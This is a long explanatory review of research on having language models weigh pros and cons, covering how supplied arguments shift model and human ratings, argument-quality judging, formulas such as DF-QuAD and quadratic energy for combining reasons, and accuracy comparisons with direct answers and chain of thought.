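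Some of the rating changes are hard to defend. One question asks what Aubrey, a police officer who has just pulled over a speeding driver, will want to do next. One wrong answer is "run away from the driver". GPT-4o argued for this answer on the grounds that the driver might turn dangerous, and against it on the grounds that a police officer has a duty to deal with the driver. After reading both arguments, people rated the answer 0.8 points higher on average, the OpenAI models 0.88 points higher and the other models 1.11 points higher.

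A weak con can mislead people even more when they see it without a pro. In another question, Riley covers their arms with a blanket to keep warm, and the correct answer is that Riley first needs to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o's con was that Riley seems to have the blanket already. People who read only this con rated the answer 3.2 points lower on average, on a scale that spans four points.

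A reason in favor of a correct answer lowered people's average rating of it by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the general ones, but raised the average rating from both groups of models. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others not to say more than they need to, so an argument for an obvious answer may make people doubt that it is obvious.

### Why the ratings moved toward the middle

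Palta and colleagues offer two compatible explanations for the results with both a pro and a con. The pro may make raters reluctant to use the bottom of the scale and the con may make them reluctant to use the top, so they choose the middle. Or raters may roughly average the effects of the two reasons. The limits of the scale also contribute, since a correct answer that starts near the top has more room to fall than to rise. But these limits can't explain all the results, because a con alone pushed wrong answers even further from the middle.

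The size of the changes suggests that the quality of the reasons had little effect on the ratings. On the social questions, a con alone lowered the OpenAI models' average rating of correct answers by 1.70 points, from 3.98, and of wrong answers by 0.74 points, from 2.26. The lowest possible rating is 1, so correct answers fell 57% of the way to the bottom and wrong answers 59%. A careful rater should find objections to correct answers less convincing, but by this measure they lowered ratings about as much. Similarly, the confidence of the volunteers in Koriat's experiment didn't depend on how strong they thought their first objection was.

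Ratings can also bunch together when models are given no reasons. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided the ends of the scale. But in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models' ratings of chatbot replies clustered near the top, with frequent ties. The Palta experiment has a baseline without reasons, so the models' usual rating habits alone don't explain its smaller gaps.

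The compression does more harm if it changes the order of individual answers. Correct answers kept a higher average rating than wrong ones in every group, but the averages don't show whether the order changed. If every rating moved the same fraction of the way toward the middle, the order would stay the same, and a researcher could stretch the scale back out. If some ratings moved much more than others, some wrong answers would overtake correct ones, and stretching the scale wouldn't fix that.

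A fixed cutoff is more vulnerable to rating errors than a ranking is. Betz's guide drops claims that the client rates as implausible, which on this scale might mean any claim below 3. On the social questions, the non-OpenAI models' average rating fell to 3.19 for correct answers and rose to 2.66 for wrong ones. With both averages so close to 3, small errors could easily put a claim on the wrong side of the cutoff.

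The experiment differs from a real pros-and-cons protocol in several ways. GPT-4o wrote all the reasons and was instructed to argue one side, whereas in a typical protocol the model produces reasons for its own decision and may leave out ones it finds silly. The prompt instructed models to consider the supplied reasons, so a model that ignored a bad one would arguably have disobeyed. It also instructed them to reply with only a rating, so most of them could not weigh the reasons in writing. The pro always came before the con, which may have affected the results.

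The raters also never had to judge whether the reasons were true. In one question, someone without a car wants to listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is a bedroom. GPT-4o objected that the bedroom is a communal space in many households. A model that first had to rate whether this was true might have discounted it. The experiment can't show whether that extra step would have prevented the compression.

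The models are also old. The newest ones, such as o3-mini and GPT-4.5, are from early 2025. The experiment first appeared that year, and its conference version followed in July 2026.

### Newer models and one-sided explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested newer models with one-sided explanations. They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Every model judged the same answers with and without a supporting explanation. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain explanation and 28.6% with a chain of thought.

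The models also became less likely to reject correct answers, by 10.7 and 11.6 percentage points. Cai and colleagues distinguished between a model becoming more willing to accept any answer and a model getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They found a clear shift toward acceptance but no clear change in the ability to tell answers apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

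Generic text written as an explanation didn't have this effect, so the models were responding to specific support for the answer. Knowing the subject only partly protected them. On a set of easy questions, 93% of which the models could answer correctly by themselves, persuasive arguments still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

The effect varies between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions. Open models, which anyone can download, were affected more on average than commercial ones. The Palta results may therefore not apply equally to the strongest models of late 2026.

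Cai and colleagues also tested some remedies on ten of the models. Compared with explanations alone, telling a model to be conservative raised its rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and having it answer the question itself before judging raised rejection by 13%. But the results varied by model, and the conservative instruction made one model slightly worse. A pros-and-cons protocol could adapt the answer-first approach by recording the model's rating before it reads any reasons. If the rating changes afterward, a person can check whether the reasons justify the change.

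### Judging which argument is better

Besides rating whether claims are true, a model has to judge how good the arguments are. Ocampo and colleagues tested this by asking 12 open models to choose the better of two arguments on the same topic or call a tie. Crowdworkers had already made the same 13,952 comparisons for each of three qualities: logic, persuasiveness, and how well the argument helps resolve a disagreement.

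The best model, Llama-70B with three examples in its prompt, agreed with the crowdworkers 52.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random answers and about 47% for always giving the crowdworkers' most common answer. The model scored 0.493 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, which Ocampo and colleagues call moderate. Kappa should be around 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement, but in this study random answers scored 0.286 and always giving the most common answer scored about 0.43, so the model did only slightly better than always giving the most common answer.

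The model did better at ranking whole sets of arguments. When the researchers combined the comparisons into an overall ranking for each topic, the model's rankings had a correlation of 0.477 with the human rankings, compared with 0.121 for always giving the most common answer.

One version of the prompt listed acceptability, relevance and sufficiency for the models to consider before they judged an argument's logic, and gave similar lists for the other two qualities. It barely helped Llama-70B, which agreed with the crowdworkers 52.4% of the time with this prompt and 52.3% with the plain one. The models only had to output their final choice, though, so a prompt that made them write separate ratings for truth, relevance and strength might work better or worse.

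The low agreement may be due as much to the human judgements as to the models. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second one would have agreed. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two human experts read pairs of legal arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by chance. Both experts rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as did the models that acted as judges. But the models consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, and neither expert did.

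In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, reasoning models' ratings were closer to people's for how positive a sentence was, where people mostly agreed with one another, than for how toxic it was, where people agreed less. On both tasks, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. Averaging might also make ratings of argument strength steadier, but if the models all rate fluent arguments too highly, their average rating will also be too high.

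## Combining the ratings into a verdict

After a model rates its reasons, it must combine the ratings into a verdict, and different methods can produce opposite verdicts from the same ratings. The model can make an overall judgement, apply a formula to an argument map, or treat each reason as evidence and update a probability.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through with all three rules. The claim is that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. A model wrote one reason for the claim, that Kepler's works were once controversial, and scored it 0.85. It also wrote one reason against the claim, based on the lack of precise historical records, and scored it 0.70.

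### Overall judgement

With the first rule, the model rereads the reasons and ratings and decides, as the client does in Betz's system.

In the Kepler example, the model might accept the claim because the pro has the higher score, or reject it because many controversial books were never banned. No formula determines the verdict, so the model can consider what the scores leave out, such as whether two reasons make the same point. But it can also ignore its own ratings, and it may reach a different verdict if it is run again on the same list.

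### A formula over an argument map

To combine the ratings with a formula, the reasons must be in a fixed structure, usually a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. This is a set of claims, each with a base score from 0 to 1, joined by links that show which claims support or attack others. "Bipolar" refers to these two kinds of link. The formula calculates each claim's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of the claims that support or attack it.

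In Freedman and colleagues' system, the map is a tree with the disputed claim at its root. Each reason has exactly one path to the root, so the calculation can start with the outermost reasons and work toward the claim. The system prompts the model to give each reason a single score, considering both whether the reason is correct and how well it supports or refutes its target.

Their main formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It dates from 2016 and is still in use, for instance in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026). Its first step combines all the supporters of a claim into one number, S, and all the attackers into another, A. If the supporters have final strengths v₁ to vₙ, then

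S = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

and S is 0 if there are no supporters. A comes from the attackers in the same way. The second step moves the claim's base score, τ, toward 1 or 0, depending on which side is stronger:

- If S = A, the final strength is τ.
- If S > A, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ)(S − A).
- If A > S, the final strength is τ − τ(A − S).

The Kepler claim has only one reason on each side, so S is 0.85 and A is 0.70. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The system labels a claim true if its strength is above 0.5, so it labels this one true. Freedman and colleagues report a strength of 0.75 for the example. The formula would give that value with a base score of about 0.71.

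### Multiplying odds

The third rule uses Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Each reason gets a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reason is a pro if its ratio is above 1 and a con if its ratio is below 1. The model starts with the odds of the claim before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by each ratio.

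Suppose a controversy over Kepler's works is three times as likely if Spain banned them as if it didn't, and finding no record of a ban is half as likely. If the odds of a ban start at 1 to 1, they become 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 60%.

This is close to the 0.575 from DF-QuAD, but only by coincidence. A score of 0.85 alone doesn't determine a likelihood ratio, because even a reason that is certainly true has a ratio of 1 if it is irrelevant to the claim.

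### Counting one reason several times

Both calculations go wrong when a list contains the same reason more than once, and language models easily produce several wordings of one idea.

Suppose a claim has a weak pro scored 0.5 and a strong con scored 0.85. With a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.325, so the system rejects the claim. If the model instead lists the weak pro three times in different words and scores each version 0.5, their combined strength is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which is more than the con's. The final strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.025, or about 0.51, and the system accepts the claim, although the rewordings add no new reason to accept it.

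The same thing happens with odds. In the Kepler example, counting the pro twice gives odds of 1 × 3 × 3 × 1/2 = 4.5, which raises the probability from 60% to about 82%.

Betz's Mercedes example lists Toyota, Honda and Subaru as three separate reasons, although all three amount to the single point that other brands exist. Zephyr made an overall judgement, which may have accounted for the overlap, but a formula would have counted all three.

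### What independence requires

The DF-QuAD combination step treats reasons like separate coin tosses. If three fair coins are tossed separately, the chance of at least one head is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Three paraphrases of the same reason are more like one toss that three people report, so the chance of a head is still 0.5.

With odds, the reasons must be independent given the claim. Once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece of evidence must not change the probability of the other. The two may be related overall. Two honest witnesses to a robbery will tend to agree because they both saw it, and they can still count as two pieces of evidence, but not if one is only repeating what the other said.

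When two reasons overlap, the correct ratio for the second is the one it has after accounting for the first. A pure paraphrase has a ratio of 1 because it adds nothing new. A partly overlapping reason may have a ratio between 1 and what it would have alone. If the second pro in the Kepler example deserved a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the odds would be 1 × 3 × 1.5 × 1/2 = 2.25, or about 69%.

### Merging duplicates

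An obvious fix is to remove repeated reasons before the calculation. In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which several models act as experts and argue with each other. They warn that repeated arguments push scores toward their limits. Their system converts each new argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it with the arguments already on the map. If it is too similar to one of them, the system normally leaves it out.

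Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar step in *MArgE*. They had small models from 2024 write separate maps of arguments about the same claim, then combined the maps either by keeping every argument or by merging similar ones. Merging made little difference, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. This may be because duplicates appeared on both sides and largely canceled out. An argument that several models produce may also be more likely to be good, in which case merging discards useful information.

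Similar wording is also a poor test of independence. "The first witness saw the van" and "the second witness saw the van" are almost identical, but they may be separate evidence. A newspaper article and a police statement may share no phrases and still rely on the same phone call. Merging similarly worded points therefore fixes simple repetition, but it can miss a shared source and remove evidence that should count.

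A protocol could instead ask the model how much each reason adds, given the earlier ones. This is what the odds calculation requires, but it relies on the model's judgement where the formula was supposed to replace it.

### DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model

A different formula can also deal with duplicates. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) distinguishes formulas that prioritize the number of attackers from those that prioritize their quality. A formula that counts only the strongest reason on each side isn't affected by paraphrases, because three reasons rated 0.5 still count as 0.5. But it would also ignore independent evidence, such as a second and third witness.

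Freedman and colleagues tried the quadratic energy model as an alternative to DF-QuAD. It adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' strengths to get an energy, E. It then calculates h = E²/(1 + E²), which is always between 0 and 1. If E is positive, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ)h. If E is negative, it is τ − τh.

For the Kepler claim, E is 0.15 and h is about 0.022, so the final strength is 0.511. The two formulas give very different results when there are many reasons, as these examples with a base score of 0.5 show.

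| Reasons | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| One pro at 0.85, one con at 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.511 |
| One pro at 0.5, one con at 0.85 | 0.325 | 0.445 |
| Three pros at 0.5, one con at 0.85 | 0.513 | 0.649 |
| Ten pros at 0.5, one con at 0.85 | 0.575 | 0.973 |
| Five pros at 0.8, three cons at 0.8 | 0.504 | 0.860 |

If the ten pros are paraphrases, the quadratic energy model distorts the result much more than DF-QuAD does, because each copy adds another 0.5 to the energy, while DF-QuAD's S can't exceed 1. But that limit is a weakness when the reasons are independent. In the last row, five good pros against three equally good cons leave the claim almost where it started, because S is close to 1 for both sides.

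*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that both rules are monotonic, which roughly means that strengthening a pro never lowers the result, but that only the quadratic energy model is strictly monotonic. Under DF-QuAD, a pro with a strength of 1 sets S to 1, and any further pros have no effect.

In Freedman and colleagues' tests, the two rules were about equally accurate, with DF-QuAD slightly ahead. The tests are weak evidence of which is better for long lists. The simplest version of their system uses one pro, one con and a base score of 0.5, so the two rules always give the same verdict, accepting the claim exactly when the pro scores higher.

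Jin and colleagues compared more rules on seven sets of questions, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. DF-QuAD was the most accurate on three sets. A different rule won on each of the other four, by at most about three percentage points. Nobody could have known in advance which rule to choose for each set.

Even on a small map, the choice of rule can change a claim's score substantially. *PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) works through a claim with a base score of 0.7 and one objection with a base score of 0.2. The objection has a supporter at 0.5 and an attacker at 0.4. DF-QuAD first raises the objection to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, then lowers the claim to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.504. A second rule, which in this example amounts to multiplying the odds by a number based on each reason's strength, gives 0.653. With a cutoff of 0.5, the claim passes under both rules, but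 a slightly stronger objection would make it fail under DF-QuAD.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) introduces several new formulas and reports that both they and DF-QuAD responded to differences between test maps that three older rules missed.

### Lopsided evidence

Many pros-and-cons prompts ask for the same number of reasons on each side, even if nearly all the evidence points one way. Freedman and colleagues' system asks for one pro and one con per claim. The model may answer "N/A" if it has no valid argument, but the prompt sets a low standard by describing a valid case as a non-zero probability that the claim is true.

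Forced balance does little harm if the model rates the reasons well. Under DF-QuAD with a neutral base score, a pro rated 0.95 and a silly con rated 0.05 give a final score of 0.95. If the model overrates the con at 0.6, the score drops to 0.675. The compressed ratings in the Palta experiment suggest such overrating is a real risk.

A quota can also exclude good reasons. Suppose there are three independent pros and one con, each rated 0.7. DF-QuAD gives about 0.64 if all four are included, but exactly 0.5 if the prompt allows only one per side. If the prompt requires three per side and the model adds two weak cons that it rates at 0.4 each, the result is about 0.54.

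Ng and colleagues let the model decide how many arguments to give, up to three for each claim, and which side they support. This is a sensible way to avoid padding, but their main comparison system worked the same way, so their results don't show how much this helps.

### Cutoffs and base scores

Some protocols discard reasons below a threshold, as Betz's guide does with implausible claims. A formula has less need for this because each low score has little effect, but several low scores can add up. Suppose a claim has one pro at 0.6 and six cons at 0.2. DF-QuAD combines the cons into 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74, and gives the claim 0.43. A cutoff at 0.3 would remove all six cons and raise the result to 0.8. That prevents a bad verdict if the cons are versions of the same quibble, but produces one if they are separate risks.

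The base score of the main claim matters even more. If it is 0.5, the reasons alone determine the decision. The alternative is to ask a model how likely the claim is and use its answer as the base score. If that answer is 0.9, DF-QuAD will reject the claim only if the combined cons exceed the combined pros by more than 0.44, so the reasons mainly act as a correction to the model's direct answer.

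In Ng and colleagues' tests, estimating the base score raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points, far more than any other design choice they examined. But the model that supplied the estimate, GPT-4o mini, was stronger than the models that wrote the arguments, so much of the gain may have come simply from using a better model's estimate.

An estimated base score can also bring back double counting. A model's rating of 0.7 for the Kepler claim may already reflect the controversy over the works. If the controversy then appears on the map as a pro, it counts once in the base score and again as a reason. Bayes' theorem similarly requires the starting odds to leave out any evidence that the calculation will use later.

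### Value trade-offs

All these rules are easier to justify for factual claims than for decisions. The claim that Spain banned Kepler's works is either true or false, so it makes sense to give it a probability of 60%, and a researcher can check whether such probabilities are calibrated over many claims. A 60% probability is harder to interpret for "The owner should repair the washing machine", because that sentence recommends an action rather than stating a fact.

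In Nowak and colleagues' peer-review example, the system weighed workload and career benefits against the available time and scored accepting the fourth request at 40%. When the researcher raised the confidence in having enough capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, the score rose to 52%. The researcher can partly check capacity against a calendar, but how much free time to give up for a career benefit is a personal judgment. Two researchers who agree on every fact could reasonably judge this differently and make different choices.

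A protocol can handle this better by separating the facts from the values. In the washing machine example, if there is a 30% chance that the repaired machine will need replacing within the year, a repair would cost an average of 180 + 0.3 × 600 = 360 dollars this year, which is 240 less than buying a new machine now. The owner should still buy one if avoiding a second breakdown is worth more than 800 dollars to them, because 0.3 × 800 = 240. A model can help estimate the 30%, but only the owner can say whether avoiding the inconvenience is worth that much. A single score for "another breakdown would be annoying" combines the chance of a breakdown with how much the owner would mind it.

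### Models' rankings compared with a formula

If models' overall judgements closely matched a formula's results, it would matter less which one was used. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely they match on 19 short online debates, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. People had already mapped which arguments supported or attacked which others.

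The researchers removed the links and gave models only a numbered list of arguments in their original order. The models had to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest, based on how they supported and attacked each other. The researchers compared these rankings with those from QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. QuAD used the full map and gave every argument a base score of 0.5. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

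With a plain prompt, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.11 for both the online debates and the play. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The best prompt gave three worked examples and had the model reason about the links and write them down before ranking. It raised the average correlation to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. Models generally did better on short debates. In the online debates, they also recovered the links better with the best prompt than without examples.

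The order of the arguments also affected the models' rankings. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the links, the correlation between Llama 3's ranking and the formula's, using the best prompt, fell from 0.45 to 0.34 for the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 for the play. The formula's ranking doesn't depend on the order, so the models' apparent grasp of the structure came partly from the order of the conversation.

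Training a model to reason didn't solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model from 2025, matched the best of the other models on the play but did worse than all of them on the online debates. It often failed to follow the required output format, which may explain part of the gap. The strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

A low correlation may not mean that the models judged badly, because the formula doesn't take the content of the arguments into account. In a debate about whether random breath tests deter drunk driving, an argument citing a 20% reduction in alcohol-related crashes got a final score of only 0.25, because another argument attacked it. An argument that many countries had seen no real fall in drunk driving got 0.75, because another argument supported it. A model that preferred the argument with the crash figures would have scored lower, although its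 choice would be easy to defend. The formula also gives 0.5 to every argument that no other argument attacks or supports, but the models had to rank all the arguments, including those tied at 0.5.

QuAD also has a flaw that DF-QuAD was designed to remove. Suppose an argument with a base score of 0.5 has one supporter at 0.5. Both formulas give it 0.75. If someone adds an objection with a strength of 0, DF-QuAD still gives 0.75, but QuAD drops to 0.625 because it averages the supporters' result with the attackers' result whenever both exist. A model that correctly gave such an objection no weight would therefore differ from the ranking that the researchers used as the correct answer.

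## Accuracy on questions with known answers

Checking whether a combination rule gives the right verdict requires questions with known answers. Freedman and colleagues tested argumentative language models, the system in the Kepler example, on three sets of 500 claims. Each set had 250 true claims and 250 false ones, so guessing would score about 50%. The researchers rewrote the claims from existing question sets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; StrategyQA, which requires combining several facts; and MedQA, which uses medical exam questions. The medical claims came with details of the patient's case.

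### From two short arguments to a verdict

The system prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and, separately, for one attacking it. Another prompt tells the model to act as an analyst and give the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid. This prompt encourages moderate numbers when the model is unsure. DF-QuAD then combines these likelihoods.

Freedman and colleagues varied the size of the map and the claim's base score. The one-layer map had one pro and one con. The two-layer map added a pro and a con for each of these, for six reasons in total. The base score was either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.

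The researchers compared these versions with three baselines. For a direct answer, the model said only whether the claim was true or false. For a confidence estimate, the model gave a number from 0 to 100, and they counted anything above 50 as "true". For chain of thought, the model reasoned in writing, and they then gave it that reasoning in a fresh conversation and asked for a final answer.

The table gives some of the results for the one-layer map, as percentages of correct verdicts. The last row gives the average for the seven models that judged all three sets, so it excludes GPT-4o.

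| Model and claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Confidence estimate | Reasons with neutral base score | Reasons with estimated base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulQA | 77 | 76 | 77 | 72 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulQA | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 61 | 65 | 59 | 54 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, StrategyQA | 73 | 72 | 70 | 56 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B, medical | 55 | 61 | 57 | 50 | 53 |
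| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |
| Average of seven models | 66 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 66 |

Mixtral's result on the TruthfulQA claims is the most favorable to the method, but it isn't typical. With an estimated base score, the one-layer version beat chain of thought in only 4 of the 22 combinations of model and claim set, tied in one and lost in 17. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still informative.

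### What the neutral base score isolates

With a neutral base score, the result depends only on the listed reasons and leaves out the model's first estimate of whether the claim is true. This was less accurate than a direct answer in 21 of the 22 combinations. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the StrategyQA claims fell from 73% to 56%, not far above guessing. The first estimates therefore contained much of the models' information about the claims that the scored reasons lacked.

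Some of that knowledge may have been in the reasons but not in the scores. Models tend to give the same few scores, so the pro and the con can easily tie. The final strength is then exactly 0.5, which isn't enough for the system to accept the claim, even if the model would have answered "true" when asked directly.

Estimating the base score restores the model's first opinion and most of the accuracy. The fairest comparison is with the confidence estimate, which the model could have given without the reasons. Adding the reasons raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 percentage points over that estimate. The second layer didn't help much either, raising the average by about one point with a neutral base score and lowering it by about half a point with an estimated one.

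### How much 500 claims can show

Mixtral's accuracy on the TruthfulQA claims rose from 77% with direct answers to 81%, a gain of 20 claims out of 500. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n claims is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.77 and n = 500, this is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is nearly 4 points in either direction.

Because both methods judged the same claims, how easily luck could produce the gap in their accuracy depends on how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on 60 claims, the pros-and-cons method was right on 40 of them and the direct answer on 20. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a hundred tries. If they disagreed on 140 claims, the split was 80 to 60, and luck would produce one at least that uneven about one time in ten. The accuracy figures alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

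Four versions of the method were also tested on 22 combinations each, giving 88 scores. Some of these are likely to beat the baseline by a few points by chance, even if the method does nothing. GPT-4o's drop from 85% to 74% with a neutral base score is a difference of 55 claims, which is much too large to be due to chance.

### Equal computation

A direct answer takes one call to the model, and the chain-of-thought baseline takes two. The one-layer version with an estimated base score takes five: two to write the reasons, two to rate them and one to rate the claim. The two-layer version takes 13. Extra calls can improve accuracy whatever the prompts are about, so a gain over a single direct answer may not come from weighing pros and cons.

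A simple way to use the same number of calls is self-consistency: asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and taking the most common answer. If a model were right 77% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the majority of five answers would be right about 92% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because models tend to repeat the same mistakes. Still, a pros-and-cons protocol that takes five calls should at least beat the majority answer from five ordinary attempts, and Freedman and colleagues did not include that baseline.

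The comparison with chain of thought was fairer in one respect, because both methods had about the same room to write. The researchers limited each reason to 128 tokens, or pieces of words, so the six reasons in a two-layer map could take up 768 tokens. Chain of thought was also limited to 768 tokens, and it was usually more accurate with far fewer calls to the model.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a direct answer, since some models reason even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore uses two baselines for its 29 open models. One asks for only the final answer. The other starts the answer for the model and cuts it off after a few words, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. The paper reports that spontaneous reasoning affects which models appear to benefit most from chain of thought. Freedman and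 colleagues restricted the open models' direct answers to "true" or "false" but didn't do this for the GPT models, so their direct baseline may not be comparable between the two groups.

### Reruns on larger and newer models

In *ART*, Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on the same three sets of claims. They also tested their own version, in which a judge model compares each pro with each con and chooses the more persuasive one. A reason's final score depends partly on how many of these comparisons it wins. The table shows the results for the largest model they used, Llama 3.3 70B from late 2024, with one pro and one con per claim.

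| Claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Freedman and colleagues' method | Version with contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 83.6% | 68.4% | 79.4% |
| StrategyQA | 81.0% | 82.4% | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Medical | 76.0% | 74.3% | 67.7% | 69.0% |

Both pros-and-cons methods did worse than simply asking the model. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that several branches of argument can add noise when a large model already reasons well step by step.

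The contests looked better with four smaller models. They beat the smaller model's chain of thought in 8 of 12 comparisons when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, but in only 4 when each small model judged its own arguments. The larger judge seems to explain much of the advantage. A user with access to it wouldn't need the small models, because its direct answers were more accurate than every pros-and-cons result in the study.

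The reruns also show that these scores depend heavily on prompts and settings. Mixtral's direct answers to the TruthfulQA claims were 77% accurate in Freedman and colleagues' test and 66.6% in Wadhwa and colleagues'. That difference is more than twice the gain that the method gave Mixtral in the original test. Freedman and colleagues had tried three prompts for each method and used separate claims to choose the best one, which is reasonable. They also noticed large variation between prompts.

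Some of the same researchers have since tried training the scoring step. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, from May 2026, tests Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on 750 claims split equally among true, false and uncertain. The system can list any number of reasons but always starts from a neutral base score. Without training, it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% when the model answered directly. Giving every reason the same score reduced accuracy to 55.5%, so the model's own ratings added about three percentage points.

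The researchers then trained a separate scorer by adjusting its ratings until the formula's verdicts came closer to known labels. This raised accuracy to 67.7%. The more appropriate comparison is with a copy of the model trained to answer directly, since both had learned from labelled examples. That copy reached 65.9%, a difference of only about 14 claims. On a second set of 1,746 real-world claims, the same scorer averaged 46.0% across the three labels, while the best directly trained model averaged 48.5%. Training can recover most of the accuracy the method loses, but it doesn't clearly make the method more accurate than a model trained to answer directly.

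### Arguing for every option

In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) had models argue for and against each possible answer to a question, rank the arguments, and choose the answer with the strongest case. In a second version, the model wrote the assumptions under which each answer would be correct and ranked them by plausibility. If a question didn't come with a list of options, the model made one first.

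In tests of nine models on nine tasks, at least one version beat chain of thought in 47 of the 81 combinations. The gains over chain of thought were larger for smaller models, at 3.2 percentage points for those under 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points for medium-sized ones and 1.0 for the two largest, Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B. The paper later gives 2.9 and 2.3 points for the small and medium groups, but smaller models still gain more.

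Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that large models can argue convincingly for wrong answers, which makes the right one harder to pick out, while small models argue for wrong answers so badly that they are easier to spot. This explanation would fit the Palta experiment, in which GPT-4o's arguments brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. If it is right, the method should become less useful as models improve.

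However, two unusual tasks account for the gains. In one, the model rates the quality of arguments, which is close to what the method makes it practice. The other measures gender bias, where Llama 3 8B scored 10.8% with chain of thought and 58.6% with arguments for and against. In an average of the published scores that excludes these two tasks, the version with arguments for and against did about two points worse than chain of thought for the seven small and medium models. On StrategyQA, for example, it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77.5% to 71.6%.

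The argument-quality results also seem to contain an error. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 1.5B have identical scores to two decimal places under all four prompts, despite their very different sizes. If someone copied one model's scores into the other's row, the average for either the small or the large models is slightly wrong.

Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy consider the method comparable in running time to chain of thought because it uses one prompt. But for a question with five options, the model must write ten arguments before it starts ranking. They didn't compare the method with running chain of thought several times to produce the same total number of words.

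### Pooling reasons from several models

If one model leaves out an important reason, another may supply it. Ng and colleagues combined reasons from three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) and had GPT-4o mini score them. They used new samples of 500 claims from the same three sources that Freedman and colleagues used.

| Method | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
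| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reasons, neutral base score, one layer | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Pooled reasons, estimated base score, two layers | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

With a neutral base score, pooling reasons was about five points more accurate than a simple vote on the StrategyQA claims and made little difference on the others. The gain didn't come from pooling alone, because a stronger model scored the reasons but had no part in the vote.

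When GPT-4o mini also estimated the base score, the system scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-4o mini alone on the TruthfulQA claims and one point higher on the StrategyQA claims, but 2.7 points lower on the medical claims. The average gain across the three sets was 0.6 points. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked medical knowledge. If so, the small models' reasons changed some of GPT-4o mini's correct answers to incorrect ones.

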